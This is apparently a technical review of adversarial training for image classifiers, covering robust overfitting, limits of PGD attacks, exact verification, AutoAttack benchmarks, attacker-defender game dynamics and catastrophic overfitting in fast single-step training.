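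Other explanations of robust overfitting don't involve the attacker's loss. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) attributes it to cuts in the learning rate, which help the network memorise patterns that don't carry over to new data. With a fixed 10-step PGD attack, larger cuts caused more overfitting. A much stronger attack, with $\epsilon$ above 10, reduced it. BETA's extra attempts may have a similar effect, although they leave $\epsilon$ unchanged. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds less overfitting at $\epsilon=2$ than at larger values and looks for the cause in the features that networks learn for each class.

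In May 2026, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* still called robust overfitting a central failure mode of adversarial training, with early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies.

### Later bilevel methods

Researchers have since adopted the bilevel form more readily than the margin objective. *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025) allows the two players to have different losses and reports that bilevel methods generally outperformed standard adversarial training and TRADES. It compares whole training algorithms, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's loss. In November 2026, *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* still used an attacker that maximises cross-entropy. Its method needs only the altered inputs that an attack returns, not the attacker's loss or gradients, so a margin attack could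 replace PGD without other changes.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) separates the players' rewards for another reason: a zero-sum attacker could earn its reward by making the defending language model produce gibberish.

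## Does training against projected-gradient attacks protect against every allowed attack?

Training against a projected-gradient attack (PGD) exposes a network only to the changes that this attack finds. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that no attack that relies only on gradients of the loss will find much higher losses than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD would withstand every such attack. They compared this to cryptography, where a cipher has to resist only attackers with a feasible amount of computation. Even if the conjecture is true, withstanding PGD is a weaker guarantee than a small robust loss, which covers every allowed change, however the attacker finds it.

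### What repeated restarts can show

The main evidence is the experiment with 100,000 random starting points per image, on five images from each of two datasets. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged isolated maxima with much higher losses could still exist, but argued first-order methods would rarely find them.

Suppose PGD reaches a higher maximum only from a share $v$ of the starting points. The probability that all 100,000 starts miss it is $(1-v)^{100{,}000}$, which is about 5% for $v=0.00003$. The experiment therefore makes larger shares unlikely, but a region with a tiny share of the volume can still be wide. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, a cube with sides 98% as long as those of the threat set fills only about one eight-millionth of the set's volume.

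Small differences in loss can also decide whether an attack succeeds. Mądry and colleagues' digit network was 93.2% accurate under 40-step PGD with one start, but 89.3% under 100-step PGD with 20 starts.

### Why finding the worst change is hard

Sinha and colleagues based their proof that the attacker's problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks on a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a shorter construction. Take any graph, and build a network with one input per vertex and two ReLUs per edge. Each pair of ReLUs computes

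$$\max(0,x_i-x_j)+\max(0,x_j-x_i)=|x_i-x_j|,$$

and the network's output $g(x)$ is the sum over all edges. The attacker may choose any inputs between 0 and 1. With the other inputs fixed, $g$ is convex in each $x_i$, so moving $x_i$ to either 0 or 1 doesn't lower the output. Some best attack therefore uses only zeros and ones, and $g$ then counts the edges that join a 0 to a 1. Maximising that count is the MAX-CUT problem, which is NP-hard.

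This construction also shows that clustered losses can all be far below the maximum. On a ring of four vertices, the maximum is 4, at $(0,1,0,1)$. Started from $(0.1,\,0.2,\,0.8,\,0.9)$, PGD moves the first input to 0 and the last to 1. Raising either middle input increases the contribution of one of its edges and decreases that of the other equally, so its gradient is zero and it does not move. The attack stops with an output of 2. From a uniformly random start, it reaches 4 only one time in three.

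A network that adds up the outputs of 100 separate rings has a maximum of 400, but PGD's results average 267 with a standard deviation of about 9, and the best of 100,000 restarts would typically reach about 310. The results cluster without extreme outliers, yet all of them are far below the maximum. Trained networks may behave quite differently from this artificial one, but the example shows that clustering alone is weak evidence that an attack is nearly perfect.

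Approximating the size of the smallest harmful change can also be hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) measures size as the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs. It shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always determine the smallest size to within a factor of roughly $\ln n$ for a network with $n$ neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9.

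Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, Soltanalian proved that adding random noise with a standard deviation of $1/2048$ to every weight doesn't make exact verification efficient in all cases, so the difficulty doesn't depend on perfectly aligned weights. The theorem concerns the worst starting network, and Soltanalian notes that it doesn't imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

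### Exact answers for small networks

For small networks, exact answers are often within reach. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned the search for a harmful change into a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the input $x$ of a ReLU lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, its output $y=\max(0,x)$ satisfies

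$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le ua,\qquad y\le x-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

Setting $a=0$ forces $y=0$, and setting $a=1$ forces $y=x$. A ReLU whose input can't change sign within the threat set doesn't need the variable $a$. In one PGD-trained network with 400 ReLUs, only about 55 needed it for an average image. Given enough time, the solver either finds a harmful change or proves that none exists.

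The table compares the adversarial risk on handwritten digits measured with PGD to its exact value. Training for the certified networks minimized an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss on attacked examples.

| Network | $\epsilon$ | Risk found by PGD | Exact risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, fully connected | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% |
| PGD-trained, convolutional | 0.1 | 4.10% | 4.21% to 7.21% |
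| Certified, convolutional | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| Certified, convolutional | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| Certified, convolutional | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| Certified, convolutional | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% |

PGD missed about 7% of the vulnerable images for the first network. For the certified networks, the share it missed rose from 6% at $\epsilon=0.1$ to 20% at $\epsilon=0.4$. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD is most likely to miss an image when the smallest harmful change is barely within the limit.

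The second row gives a range because the solver ran out of time on some images. PGD-trained networks can be especially hard to verify. The network in that row had an average of 546 undecided ReLUs, compared with 121 in a certified network of the same design, and took 136 seconds per image to verify instead of 3.5.

### PGD-trained networks under stronger attacks

For larger networks, researchers rely on stronger attacks, which still give only a lower bound on the risk. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic networks. Accuracy under attack was lower than reported for all but one network, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

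The table compares networks trained with PGD or TRADES with four defences that did much worse. Wang and Zhang, Pang and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues designed their defences for CIFAR-10, while Taghanaki and colleagues designed theirs for digits. The last two columns show results for two of AutoAttack's component attacks, AutoPGD with cross-entropy and the query-only Square Attack.

| Network | Published accuracy under attack | AutoAttack | AutoPGD alone | Square Attack alone |
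|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.0% | 44.8% | 53.1% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 56.4% | 53.1% | 55.3% | 59.4% |
| Mądry and colleagues, digits | 89.6% | 88.5% | 90.6% | 88.6% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 26.9% | 69.6% | 66.8% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 0.0% | 89.5% | 35.8% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% | 18.5% | 40.0% | 20.4% |
| Taghanaki and colleagues | 64.3% | 0.0% | 30.5% | 0.0% |

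The first three networks lost between 1 and 3.4 points, while the other four lost between 31 and 64. In the last four rows, Square Attack did more damage than AutoPGD despite having less information, a warning sign that the gradients AutoPGD followed were unreliable. Pang and colleagues' network looked 89.5% accurate under AutoPGD with cross-entropy, but a version of AutoPGD that used another loss and targeted particular wrong labels made the network misclassify every image.

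Gradients helped the attacker on the CIFAR-10 networks in the first two rows. But on all nine digit networks that Croce and Hein tested, including the PGD-trained one, Square Attack did at least as much damage as any gradient attack. A network that withstands gradient attacks can therefore still be vulnerable to other allowed changes, although the difference for the PGD-trained network was only about two points.

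The literal form of the conjecture is also slightly less accurate than its practical version. First-order attacks with adaptive step sizes and other losses find errors that ordinary PGD misses. But for networks trained with PGD, later attacks have reduced robust accuracy by only a few percentage points.

### How adversarially trained networks rank now

Adversarial training still leads the public rankings. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, trained with 300 million synthetic images, was 93.7% accurate on unaltered images and 73.7% accurate under AutoAttack with $\epsilon=8$. The second entry adds an operation called MeanSparse to the same network. It scored 75.3% under AutoAttack but ranks lower because it scored 73.1% under an attack adapted to that operation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the same top network in June.

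On CIFAR-100, the top network on RobustBench was also adversarially trained and had 42.7% accuracy under attack. A later attack called MALT lowered its accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

These are the best results, and the average is lower. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) reports that the 98 CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench for this threat set averaged 53.4% accuracy under attack. On unaltered images, they were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

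The threat set may make a perfect score impossible. Bartoldson et al. (2024) predicted in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% however much computation training used. They estimated that people would also level off near 90%, because some allowed changes produce images that no longer match their original labels. Part of the remaining risk may therefore come from a poorly chosen threat set rather than a weakness of the network.

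### A guarantee for two-layer networks

The kernel theorems of Gao and colleagues bound the loss under the training attack without analysing how good that attack is. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) analyses both the attack and the training. The network $f$ has the same form as the one-hidden-layer network in the kernel theorems, with $m$ hidden units, trainable hidden weights $W$ and output weights fixed here at $1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$. The activation is a leaky ReLU, $\max(cz,z)$, with slope 1 for positive inputs and a smaller slope $c>0$ for negative ones. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to $\epsilon$.

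Like Robey and colleagues, Mianjy and Arora object that an attacker who maximises cross-entropy is raising an upper bound on errors. With $z=yf(x)$, the defender minimises $\log(1+e^{-z})$, but their attacker maximises the reflected loss

$$-\log(1+e^{z}).$$

Both losses rise as $z$ falls, so with two classes the same change is best for both, but PGD searches for it differently under each loss. At $z=10$, where the network is confidently right, cross-entropy has a slope of about $-0.00005$ and the reflected loss has a slope of almost $-1$, so PGD keeps moving when it uses the reflected loss. The reflected loss is also concave in $z$, which the proof needs.

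Let $p(x')=1/(1+e^{yf(x')})$ be the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. Call a change $\beta$-effective if it gives a score of at least $\beta$ in favour of the wrong label after $W$ has been rescaled to length 1. If such a change $x^*$ exists and $\beta\ge2\epsilon(1-c)$, then $T$ steps of PGD with step size $\eta\le1/\|W\|^2$ find a change $x_T$ with

$$p(x^*)\ \le\ 2\,p(x_T)+\frac{4\epsilon^2}{\eta T}.$$

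Reducing the last term to $a/2$ takes $8\epsilon^2\|W\|^2/a$ steps at the largest allowed step size. With $\epsilon=0.1$, $\|W\|=10$ and $a=0.05$, that is 160 steps. The factor of 2 remains however long the attack runs. If the best change gives the wrong label a probability of 0.6, PGD may stop at 0.3, where the network is still right. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that PGD finds an error whenever one exists, but it is strong enough for the next step of the argument.

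That step shows that training makes the average of $p(x_T)$ small on new data. It works for any allowed attack, because a plane that separates the original data with margin $\gamma>\epsilon$ still separates the altered data with margin at least $\gamma-\epsilon$. If the average of $p(x_T)$ is small, so is the average of $p(x^*)$ over inputs with an effective attack. Since $p(x^*)$ is at least $\tfrac12$ on each of these inputs, there can't be many of them. For small initial weights, training visits a network for which at most a share $2a$ of new inputs, in expectation, have a $\beta$-effective attack, within about

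$$\frac{64\,(R+\epsilon)^2}{(\gamma-\epsilon)^2c^2a^2}$$

steps, where $R$ is the largest length of an input. The width $m$ doesn't appear. With $R=1$, $\gamma=0.2$, $\epsilon=0.1$, $c=0.5$ and $a=0.05$, this comes to about 12 million steps for a bound of 10%.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- There are two classes, and a plane through the origin separates them with a margin larger than $\epsilon$.
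- The network has one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs and fixed output weights.
- The attacker uses the reflected loss and a Euclidean threat set, with smaller steps as the weights grow.
- Every training step uses a new example.
- Attacks that succeed by less than $\beta$ don't count.

The assumption about the data is the most restrictive because, as Mianjy and Arora acknowledge, a linear classifier would already be robust on such data. The minimum $\beta$, which is 0.1 in the example, also matters because no score there can exceed 1.1 once $W$ has length 1. The proof also assumes that any two points in the threat set are at most $\epsilon$ apart, but they can be $2\epsilon$ apart, and correcting this doubles the minimum $\beta$.

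A corollary allows $\beta$ to be arbitrarily small, provided the fixed output weights shrink with it. But this shrinks every score in the same proportion, so the same range of narrow successes remains outside the guarantee. The minimum falls to zero only when $c=1$ and the network is linear.

In an experiment with the digits 0 and 1, Euclidean PGD against a network without adversarial training produced an error rate of 0.3% with cross-entropy and 25.6% with the reflected loss. Attacks that use only the sign of the gradient did equally well with both losses, which fits the explanation that cross-entropy's gradients were too small. On CIFAR-10, training with the reflected loss made almost no difference to robustness.

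### Learning with access only to an attacker

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) asked what any learning algorithm can guarantee if it knows the threat set only through an attacker. Their theory doesn't depend on gradients or a particular network.

They start with a perfect attacker. Given a classifier and a labelled example, it either returns a harmful allowed change or confirms that none exists. Their simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, resembles adversarial training:

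1. Run the attacker on each training example in turn.
2. After every successful attack, add the altered example with its correct label to a list, and update the classifier with an online learner, an algorithm that learns from one mistake at a time.
3. Stop after a full pass in which no attack succeeds.

The algorithm must stop if the online learner can make only a limited number of mistakes. The smallest limit any online learner can guarantee is the Littlestone dimension, $L$, of the family of classifiers. For a family of 1,024 thresholds on a line, $L=10$, because a learner that always picks the middle remaining threshold rules out half of them with each mistake.

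If some classifier in the family is perfectly robust, CycleRobust needs a number of examples of order $(L+\log(1/\delta))/a$ to reach an adversarial risk of at most $a$ on new data, with probability $1-\delta$. This guarantee covers every change in the threat set, whatever that set is. But $L$ can be huge. Its general upper bound is the number of bits needed to specify a classifier, which is 320 million for a network with 10 million 32-bit weights.

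Montasser and colleagues also proved that a learner with only a perfect attacker can succeed for every threat set if and only if $L$ is finite. A learner that knows the threat set explicitly needs only a finite VC dimension. Thresholds that can be any real number have a finite VC dimension but an infinite $L$, so a learner can handle them for every threat set if it knows that set explicitly, but not if it has only a perfect attacker.

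Another of their algorithms needs a number of examples that doesn't depend on $L$, but the number of queries it makes to the attacker may be exponential in the VC dimension. More data can't fully replace queries. For a class of $n$ thresholds, any learner needs on the order of $\log n$ queries even if it knows the data distribution exactly, because it still has to discover which changes are allowed.

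With real, imperfect attacks such as PGD, the guarantee depends on when the learner can respond. Suppose some classifier in the family is perfectly robust, and the learner keeps learning after deployment, seeing the altered input and the correct label after every successful attack. Then at most $L$ attacks succeed, even if the attacker changes its method.

A learner that must fix its classifier before deployment gets a weaker guarantee. It can attack a stream of new examples, update the classifier after each successful attack, and release one that has withstood enough attacks in a row. Suppose the target error is 5%. A classifier with a higher error withstands 150 attacks in a row with probability of only 0.05%. With $L=10$, the learner goes through at most 11 classifiers, so 1,650 examples are enough to find one that withstands 150 in a row. The chance that this classifier's error exceeds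 5% is about 0.5%.

Like the theorem of Gao and colleagues, this guarantee covers only the attacker used in training. Montasser and colleagues left open what kind of access would guarantee robustness to a whole family of attacks, such as first-order attacks. The conjecture about PGD assumes something close to such a guarantee.

### When robustness to the attack covers the whole threat set

For any classifier and any attack limited to the threat set,

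$$\text{adversarial risk}=\text{error under the attack}+\text{share of harmful changes it misses},$$

where the last term is the share of inputs that the attack leaves correctly classified although some allowed change would cause an error. For the PGD-trained digit network with an exact risk of 9.74%, the two terms are 9.03% and 0.71%.

A model that is robust to the training attack is therefore robust to the whole threat set if both terms are small on new data. The first term can be small on the training set but much larger on new inputs, as happens in robust overfitting.

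The second term has to be small for the final network, not only for earlier ones. Training favours any weights on which the attack fails, whether the network has become robust or the attack has become ineffective. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with a single gradient step and a large $\epsilon$, the networks learned to withstand that attack but had no robustness to PGD.

Robustness also depends on the number of attack steps used in training. Mianjy and Arora trained CIFAR-10 networks against PGD with $\epsilon=8$ and tested them under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. Accuracy was 20% after training with 2-step attacks, 34% with 4 steps, and 49% with either 16 or 32.

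Proving that the attack misses little requires special structure, such as a linear classifier or a heavy distance penalty. Without it, one can check the finished network. If a verifier proves a lower bound on the network's accuracy under every allowed change, subtracting that bound from the accuracy under attack gives the largest share of images on which the attack could have missed a harmful change. For one digit network trained to permit such proofs, Croce and Hein list a proven accuracy of at least 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack missed harmful changes on at most 0.64% of images. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the AutoAttack result shows that the published accuracy under attack was at least 3 points too high, but it gives no upper limit on the error.

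## Why can attacker and defender go round in circles?

Even a perfect attack doesn't guarantee that training converges, because each player responds to what the other has just done. The simplest example is the payoff $f(x,y)=xy$, where the defender picks $x$ to minimize the payoff and the attacker picks $y$ to maximize it. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$.

### Spirals and averages

Suppose both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time:

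$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t .$$

Squaring and adding the two updates gives $x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2)$, so every step takes the players further from the equilibrium. With $\eta=0.1$, they circle it about once every 63 steps and end each circuit 37% further out. Halving the step size reduces this to 17% per circuit, but no fixed step size brings them inward. If the players take turns instead, so that the attacker sees the new $x$, then $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ stays constant and they stay on the same ellipse.

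The averages behave better. Adding up the defender's steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}y_t=\frac{x_0-x_T}{\eta T}.$$

On the ellipse, $x_T$ stays bounded, so the average of $y$ goes to zero, and so does the average of $x$. On the outward spiral, $x_T$ grows too fast for the averages to go to zero, unless the step size shrinks over time.

A similar result holds for every payoff convex in $x$ and concave in $y$. A player's regret is the average loss that the best single strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have avoided. If both players' regret is at most $r$, neither can gain more than $2r$ by deviating from the pair of averaged strategies. But low regret guarantees nothing about the current strategies. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 proof by Mertikopoulos and colleagues that a standard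 family of low-regret algorithms cycles.

For neural networks, averaging strategies means keeping the networks from all rounds and drawing one at random for each query. Averaging their weights is not the same thing, because the loss isn't convex in the weights.

How far each player moves per round also affects whether play cycles. The table shows this for $xy$, with $x$ and $y$ both between $-1$ and $1$.

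| Attacker | Defender | What happens to $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Small step | Small step | Circles around 0 |
| Best response | Best response | Jumps between $-1$ and $1$ |
| Best response | Small step | Settles within about one step of 0 |

In the last row, the defender takes gradient steps on the worst-case loss $|x|$, as in Cevher's example, and this loss is smallest at the equilibrium. Ordinary adversarial training is meant to work this way, with the attack bringing the loss close to its maximum before the defender takes one small step on the weights.

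### A linear game that never settles

Balcan and colleagues analysed the case where both players make full best responses. The defender trains a linear classifier $w$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w^\top(x+\delta))\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

and the attacker may change each feature by up to $\epsilon$. Feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ in class $+1$ and $-\mu_i$ in class $-1$, and the features are independent given the label. A feature is robust if $|\mu_i|>\epsilon$. Otherwise it is non-robust, because the attacker can move its mean to zero or past it.

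The worst attack on a linear classifier is $\delta=-y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which shifts every point in a class by the same vector. Balcan and colleagues proved that if the weight on a non-robust feature is positive in one round, it is zero or negative in the next, and if it is negative, it is then zero or positive.

With one noiseless feature of mean 0.1, $\epsilon=0.25$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the defender's best weight is $2m$, where $m$ is the attacked mean of class $+1$.

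- On unaltered data, $m=0.1$ and the defender chooses a weight of 0.2.
- The attacker lowers the feature by 0.25 in class $+1$ and raises it by 0.25 in class $-1$. Now $m=-0.15$, and the best weight is $-0.3$.
- A negative weight makes the attacker reverse direction. Now $m=0.35$, and the best weight is 0.7.
- The attacked mean returns to $-0.15$, and the last two rounds repeat for ever.

At the equilibrium, the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.1. Both classes then have mean zero, so the feature carries no information and the defender's best weight on it is zero. When the weight is zero, no attack affects the loss, so the attacker has no reason to change the shift. But an attacker who maximises the loss also has no reason to choose this shift in the first place, and almost any other shift would make the feature useful to the defender again.

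Averaging the strategies in this cycle doesn't help, because a best response to the latest attack alone can have high regret. The weights $-0.3$ and $0.7$ average 0.2, which is the weight for unaltered data. If the defender instead trains on the altered data from all rounds so far, the weight after $t$ rounds is at most $0.6/t$, and the attacks average out to the equilibrium shift of 0.1.

### Non-convergence and the robust equilibrium

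A flipping sign rules out convergence only if the weight doesn't shrink to zero. Balcan and colleagues therefore studied data with one strong feature, which equals the label with probability $p$, and many weak ones with means below $\epsilon/2$. If the weak features have standard deviations of at most $\sigma$, where $\sigma\ge1$, and their means form a vector of length $M$, the weights never converge when

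$$p<1-\frac12\Big(\frac{\sigma}{M}+\frac{\lambda}{2M^2}\Big)-\frac12\sqrt{\frac2\lambda}\,\sigma .$$

This result requires many weak features and a large $\lambda$. For example, it holds for $p=0.7$, $\sigma=1$, $\lambda=10$, $\epsilon=0.25$ and 10,000 weak features with mean 0.1. For these values, the proof guarantees that each round moves the weights by at least 2% of their length. This rules out convergence, but it doesn't prove that the swings are large.

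The game nevertheless has a pure equilibrium, in which the attacker moves the mean of every non-robust feature to zero. Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium gives these features zero weight and that all equilibria have the same classifier. The classifier is unique because the equilibria of a zero-sum game are interchangeable. Any two equilibrium classifiers would therefore both be best responses to the same attack, and the penalty on large weights allows only one best response. This classifier is robust in the sense that it ignores non-robust features, but it may not be accurate. If every feature is non-robust, it has zero weights and can't tell the classes apart.

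### Why the closed-form loss avoids the cycle

Substituting the worst attack into the loss leaves an ordinary minimisation problem, which Balcan and colleagues call optimal adversarial training:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w^\top x+\epsilon\|w\|_1)\big]+\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2 .$$

This loss is convex and already includes the attacker's reply to every $w$, so only the defender still has to optimize. Near $w=0$ in the example with one feature, the loss equals $1-0.1w+0.25|w|$ plus the weight penalty. Its slope is about $0.15$ just above zero and $-0.35$ just below, so the minimum is at zero.

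These slopes are the attacked means with their signs reversed. The gradient that the defender computes with the attack held fixed is therefore also the gradient of the closed-form loss, as Danskin's theorem implies for any weight other than zero. A full best response and a gradient step differ only in how far they move the weight. A full best response to the fixed attack moves it far past zero, to $-0.3$ or $0.7$. If the defender takes one gradient step of size 0.1 per attack, the weight ends up within 0.035 of zero.

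The experiments also showed instability. On an artificial data set with 2,000 features, $p=0.7$, $\epsilon=0.02$ and weak-feature means of 0.01, alternating training reached 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. Training with the closed-form loss gave 70% on both, which matches how often the strong feature is right. However, with the paper's setting of $\lambda=0.01$, the right-hand side of the theorem's condition is negative, so the theorem does not cover this experiment.

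A linear classifier for the digits 0 and 1 behaved similarly with $\epsilon=64$ on the 0-to-255 scale. After ten rounds of five gradient steps each, accuracy under attack was about 20% with alternating training and 80% with the closed-form loss. With one step per round, the two methods did about equally well. A second step lowered the accuracy of alternating training by 10 points, and a third brought the loss to almost 20.

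Ordinary adversarial training takes one step per attack, so these results don't show that it cycles. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes optimal play in every round, and they leave networks without a closed-form attack to future work.

### When the attack takes a single step

Small weight updates are reliable only if the attack stays close to a best response. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces PGD's many steps with one, which saves most of the computation, but the attack can stop working during training. Accuracy under PGD then suddenly falls to zero, a failure that Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*.

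The experiments used networks trained on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=8$, starting the step either from the original image or from a random point in the threat set. The average change follows from how the method draws the starting point and clips the result.

| Start | Step size | Average change per colour value | Unaltered images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8 | 8 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
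| Random | 8 | 6 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10 | 6.9 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16 | 8 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

Wong and colleagues concluded that training with random starts is as effective as PGD training. Their own 7-step PGD run reached 50.7%, but it took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for training with random starts.

They attributed the two failures to a lack of variety in the attacks, which always change every value by the full $\epsilon$. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that random starts help mainly by making the changes smaller, and reports that random starts don't prevent the collapse. The table fits both explanations. A later benchmark supports the warning. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) measured 43.1% accuracy under AutoAttack for random starts, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points across three runs.

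*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) had already described the underlying problem. Single-step training has a "degenerate global minimum", which *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) writes as

$$L(\theta,x_{\text{FGSM}},y)\ \ll\ \max_{x'}L(\theta,x',y).$$

Training has distorted the loss surface instead of making the network robust, so the loss is low at the one point the attack reaches but high elsewhere in the threat set.

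In *SORA* (2026), Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues found such bending along the attack's own direction. In a collapsed network, a single step of size 2 lowered accuracy sharply, while accuracy at the full training size can exceed accuracy on unaltered images. This is possible if the change itself reveals the label, as it did for the classifier with swapped strips in the Gaussian example. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likewise compares the collapse to a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a particular answer. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same problem for a one-step attack other than FGSM.

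### What happens during the collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights every 100 batches as its robustness collapsed. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0, so the training attack had become almost useless.

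Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and its accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout. Along the straight line from this average to the collapsed weights, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD fell by about three quarters. Minimising the training loss therefore did almost nothing to move the weights back towards robustness.

The average is also better than the current point when the players circle in $xy$, but for a different reason. Here the average mainly lags behind a drift in one direction. In 4 of 11 collapsed runs from the benchmark, the average collapsed too, 6 to 24 epochs later.

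Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops 8 points below its best. Combined with a modified loss, it gave 50.5% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, level with PGD training, and none of four runs collapsed. The evidence for the reset itself is thin, because only one of those runs triggered it. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also fails with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts as well.

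Other remedies act earlier. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* penalises differences between gradients within the threat set. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradients at the start and end of the attack, which training computes anyway. In one run, this measure began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

Pan and Yao compared more than twenty training methods with the same network and settings. They conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10 this holds only against PGD training without weight averaging, which reached 44.3%. With averaging, PGD training reached 50.5%, while the best fast method reached 50.1% in about 40% of the time.

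### Attacks from other models and learned attacks

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* removes the feedback between the players by adding images altered to fool other networks, which were trained in advance. The defender can't lower the loss on these images by disabling the attack. The attacks also can't cause a cycle, because they don't change in response to the defender. But the defender now moves second, whereas a real attacker can adapt to the finished network.

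Later attacks largely overcame this protection without access to the defended network. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) made altered images using four ordinary networks and tested them on those four and on three networks from ensemble adversarial training. The average success rate across all seven was above 98.6%, so even if the attack never failed on the four source networks, it must have succeeded about 97% of the time on the other three.

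PGD starts afresh on each input, so its result depends only on the current classifier and the starting point. A learned attacker is instead a network that produces the alterations, and its weights change gradually. This is also true when the attacker is a language model. Both players then take small steps, as in the first row of the $xy$ table, and the attacker may lag behind the defender.

In 2020, Bose and colleagues used such a game to build attacks rather than defences. Their framework looks for altered inputs that fool an unseen model from a known family. The attacker moves first and needs one attack that works against every likely classifier.

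For defence, several fast training methods learn only part of the attack. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes FGSM-SDI, which learns the starting point for each image. Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose step sizes. In *AT-Field* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues list 46.3% accuracy under AutoAttack for FGSM-SDI on CIFAR-10, compared with 42.8% for random starts. FGSM-PGI reached 48.6% by reusing alterations from earlier in training, so learning the starting point wasn't necessary to improve on random starts.

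### Do batches of training data play against each other?

Xu and colleagues look for cycles in a different game, whose players are the training examples. Examples in the same batch share one loss, so they play a potential game, in which a single function measures what each player gains by changing strategy. Gradient descent works well in such games. Examples in different batches may conflict, and Xu and colleagues argue that these conflicts cause cycles. They expect most conflicts to occur between examples with similar features but different labels, and attacks make such pairs more common.

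The argument is that, when each batch's loss is approximated by a linear function of the weights, two losses must either rise and fall together or move in opposite directions. This is true only when there is a single weight. In the example for Danskin's theorem, the two tied attacks had conflicting gradients, yet changing the weights in one direction lowered both losses.

Conflict between batches also doesn't imply a persistent cycle. Suppose two batches have losses $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta+1)^2$. Between $-1$ and $1$, every small step that lowers one loss raises the other. Alternating gradient steps of size 0.1 eventually move $\theta$ back and forth between about $-0.11$ and $0.11$. With smaller steps, this range shrinks toward the joint optimum at zero, whereas in the $xy$ game smaller steps slow the circling but don't stop it.

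For each altered example, the AT-Field method finds the unaltered training example with the most similar features and adds that example's loss with a weight of 0.1. It doesn't require the two labels to differ, although the theory does. Replacing the most similar example with a random one removed the benefit, so the matching seems to matter, but this doesn't confirm the game-theoretic explanation.

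The gains in robustness are small. The table compares AT-Field with TDAT, the fast training method it builds on.

| Test | TDAT | AT-Field |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 82.25% | 83.07% |
| CIFAR-10, 50-step PGD | 55.90% | 56.73% |
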